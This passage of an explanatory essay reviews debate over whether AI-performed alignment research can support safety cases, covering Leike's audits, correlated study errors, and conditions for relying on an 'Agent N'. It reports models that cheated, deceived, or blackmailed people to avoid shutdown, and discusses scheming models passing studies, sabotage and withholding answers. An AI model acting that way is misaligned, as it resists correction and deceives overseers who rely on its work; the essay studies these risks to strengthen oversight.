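Carlsmith's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is mostly about how much experiments can settle. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for a human-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances. A critic of his essay replied that ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual judgement, since a measurement can be perfectly repeatable and still not measure what the scientists think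 it does. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests such a mistake, another experiment can usually test for it. The critic then pointed out that people can check an agent's claim that an analysis has a particular gap, but they usually can't check a claim that nothing is missing, which is the kind a safety assessment needs.

How much all this matters depends on how far people withdraw from the research. Carlsmith's goal, AI that matches top human experts, allows for people to keep supervising it. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Joshua Clymer's 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* addresses a more demanding goal, AI that developers trust enough to replace human researchers. By Carlsmith's account, an AI could meet his standard without being ready for that. While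 people still review the work, they may notice a mistake that the developers' tests missed. Before replacing them, developers need good reason to believe that the AI can find such mistakes itself.

### Leike's case for gradual progress

Leike bases his optimism on how Anthropic's models changed during 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that he was nervous early that year, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning often cheated or deceived people. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much better on alignment in automated audits than the models released in May. Some simple changes had large effects. For example, adding one set of training data reduced "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests.

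He calls these audits very imperfect, though he says other tests and users' experience suggest the same conclusion. The audits can measure only behaviour that someone already knows how to recognise.

He also suggests that for work requiring research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, agents could try many ideas, including bad ones, and people could pick out the interesting results afterwards. Agents could then repeat the most important experiments many times. Repetition would guard well against bad luck and careless mistakes, but not against a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares.

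A reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised a broader version of this objection. The reader argued that human science can correct itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Small judgements also run through all of an agent's work, from how it organises code to which results it plots, so nobody can separate out the fuzzy parts and check only those. Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, so they could spot a recurring error and tell the agents to avoid it. He also thinks that most of the small judgements don't matter much. Both answers depend on reviewers being able to recognise the errors that matter, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

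### Whether people would simply trust the work less

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that companies won't take research done by AI at face value. People will know that some of it is bad, even if they can't tell which parts, and will give all of it less weight. They might treat millions of AI-written papers like a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence, and people would stay closer to their earlier beliefs.

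Careful readers may well discount the studies, but a general discount doesn't correct for an assumption that the studies share. Suppose the company in the ten-study example discounts each study heavily, by assuming that a scheming model would have a 60% chance of looking safe in it, not 30%. If the company still treats the studies as independent, it will put the probability of scheming at 1.7%, when the correct figure is about 9%. To choose the right discount, it would have to know how strongly the studies' errors are correlated.

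Another specialist, who tests AI that controls physical machines, argues that Bowkis and colleagues treat too much of the problem as impossible to supervise. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for types of situation they missed. This could turn part of a vague overall judgement into something people can check. The specialist concedes that this method doesn't help combine connected evidence and can't establish whether a test is relevant to alignment.

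Better tools for reviewers might also help. An interface could let reviewers rerun each study and see its hypothesis, along with the datasets and assumptions it shares with other studies. If they found a fault in one dataset, they would immediately know which studies to doubt. One researcher who has built prototypes has not yet found a version worth adopting.

### Conditions for relying on the research

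What a company has to show depends on how it plans to use Agent N. If people check all the code that Agent N writes, ordinary testing may be enough. If Agent N's assessment will largely decide whether to deploy Agent N+1, the company should be able to show that:

- Agent N is not sabotaging the research. The evidence for this should not depend on Agent N's own account, or on the word of another copy of it.
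- Its training rewarded correct answers to the kinds of question that the assessment depends on. Where human judgement is unreliable, the system should leave the question open.
- Training came close to the best strategy under that reward, so Agent N is unlikely to be withholding better answers.
- Agent N stays honest in use, and the developers can correct it before a few errors do serious harm. The decision to deploy Agent N+1 needs separate support, because a low average error rate doesn't make a single irreversible decision safe.
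- Reviewers can find the mistakes Agent N makes, including those that no person would make. The company could measure this by planting errors in a large body of research and counting how many the reviewers miss.
- Agent N's results on questions with known answers predict how well it does on harder ones. Someone should have tested this on finished research whose outcome Agent N had not seen.
- The assessment lists the assumptions that its studies share, and its estimate of the risk takes into account the chance that each one is false.
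- The company has enough time to investigate a bad or unclear result, and is willing to delay deployment while it does so.
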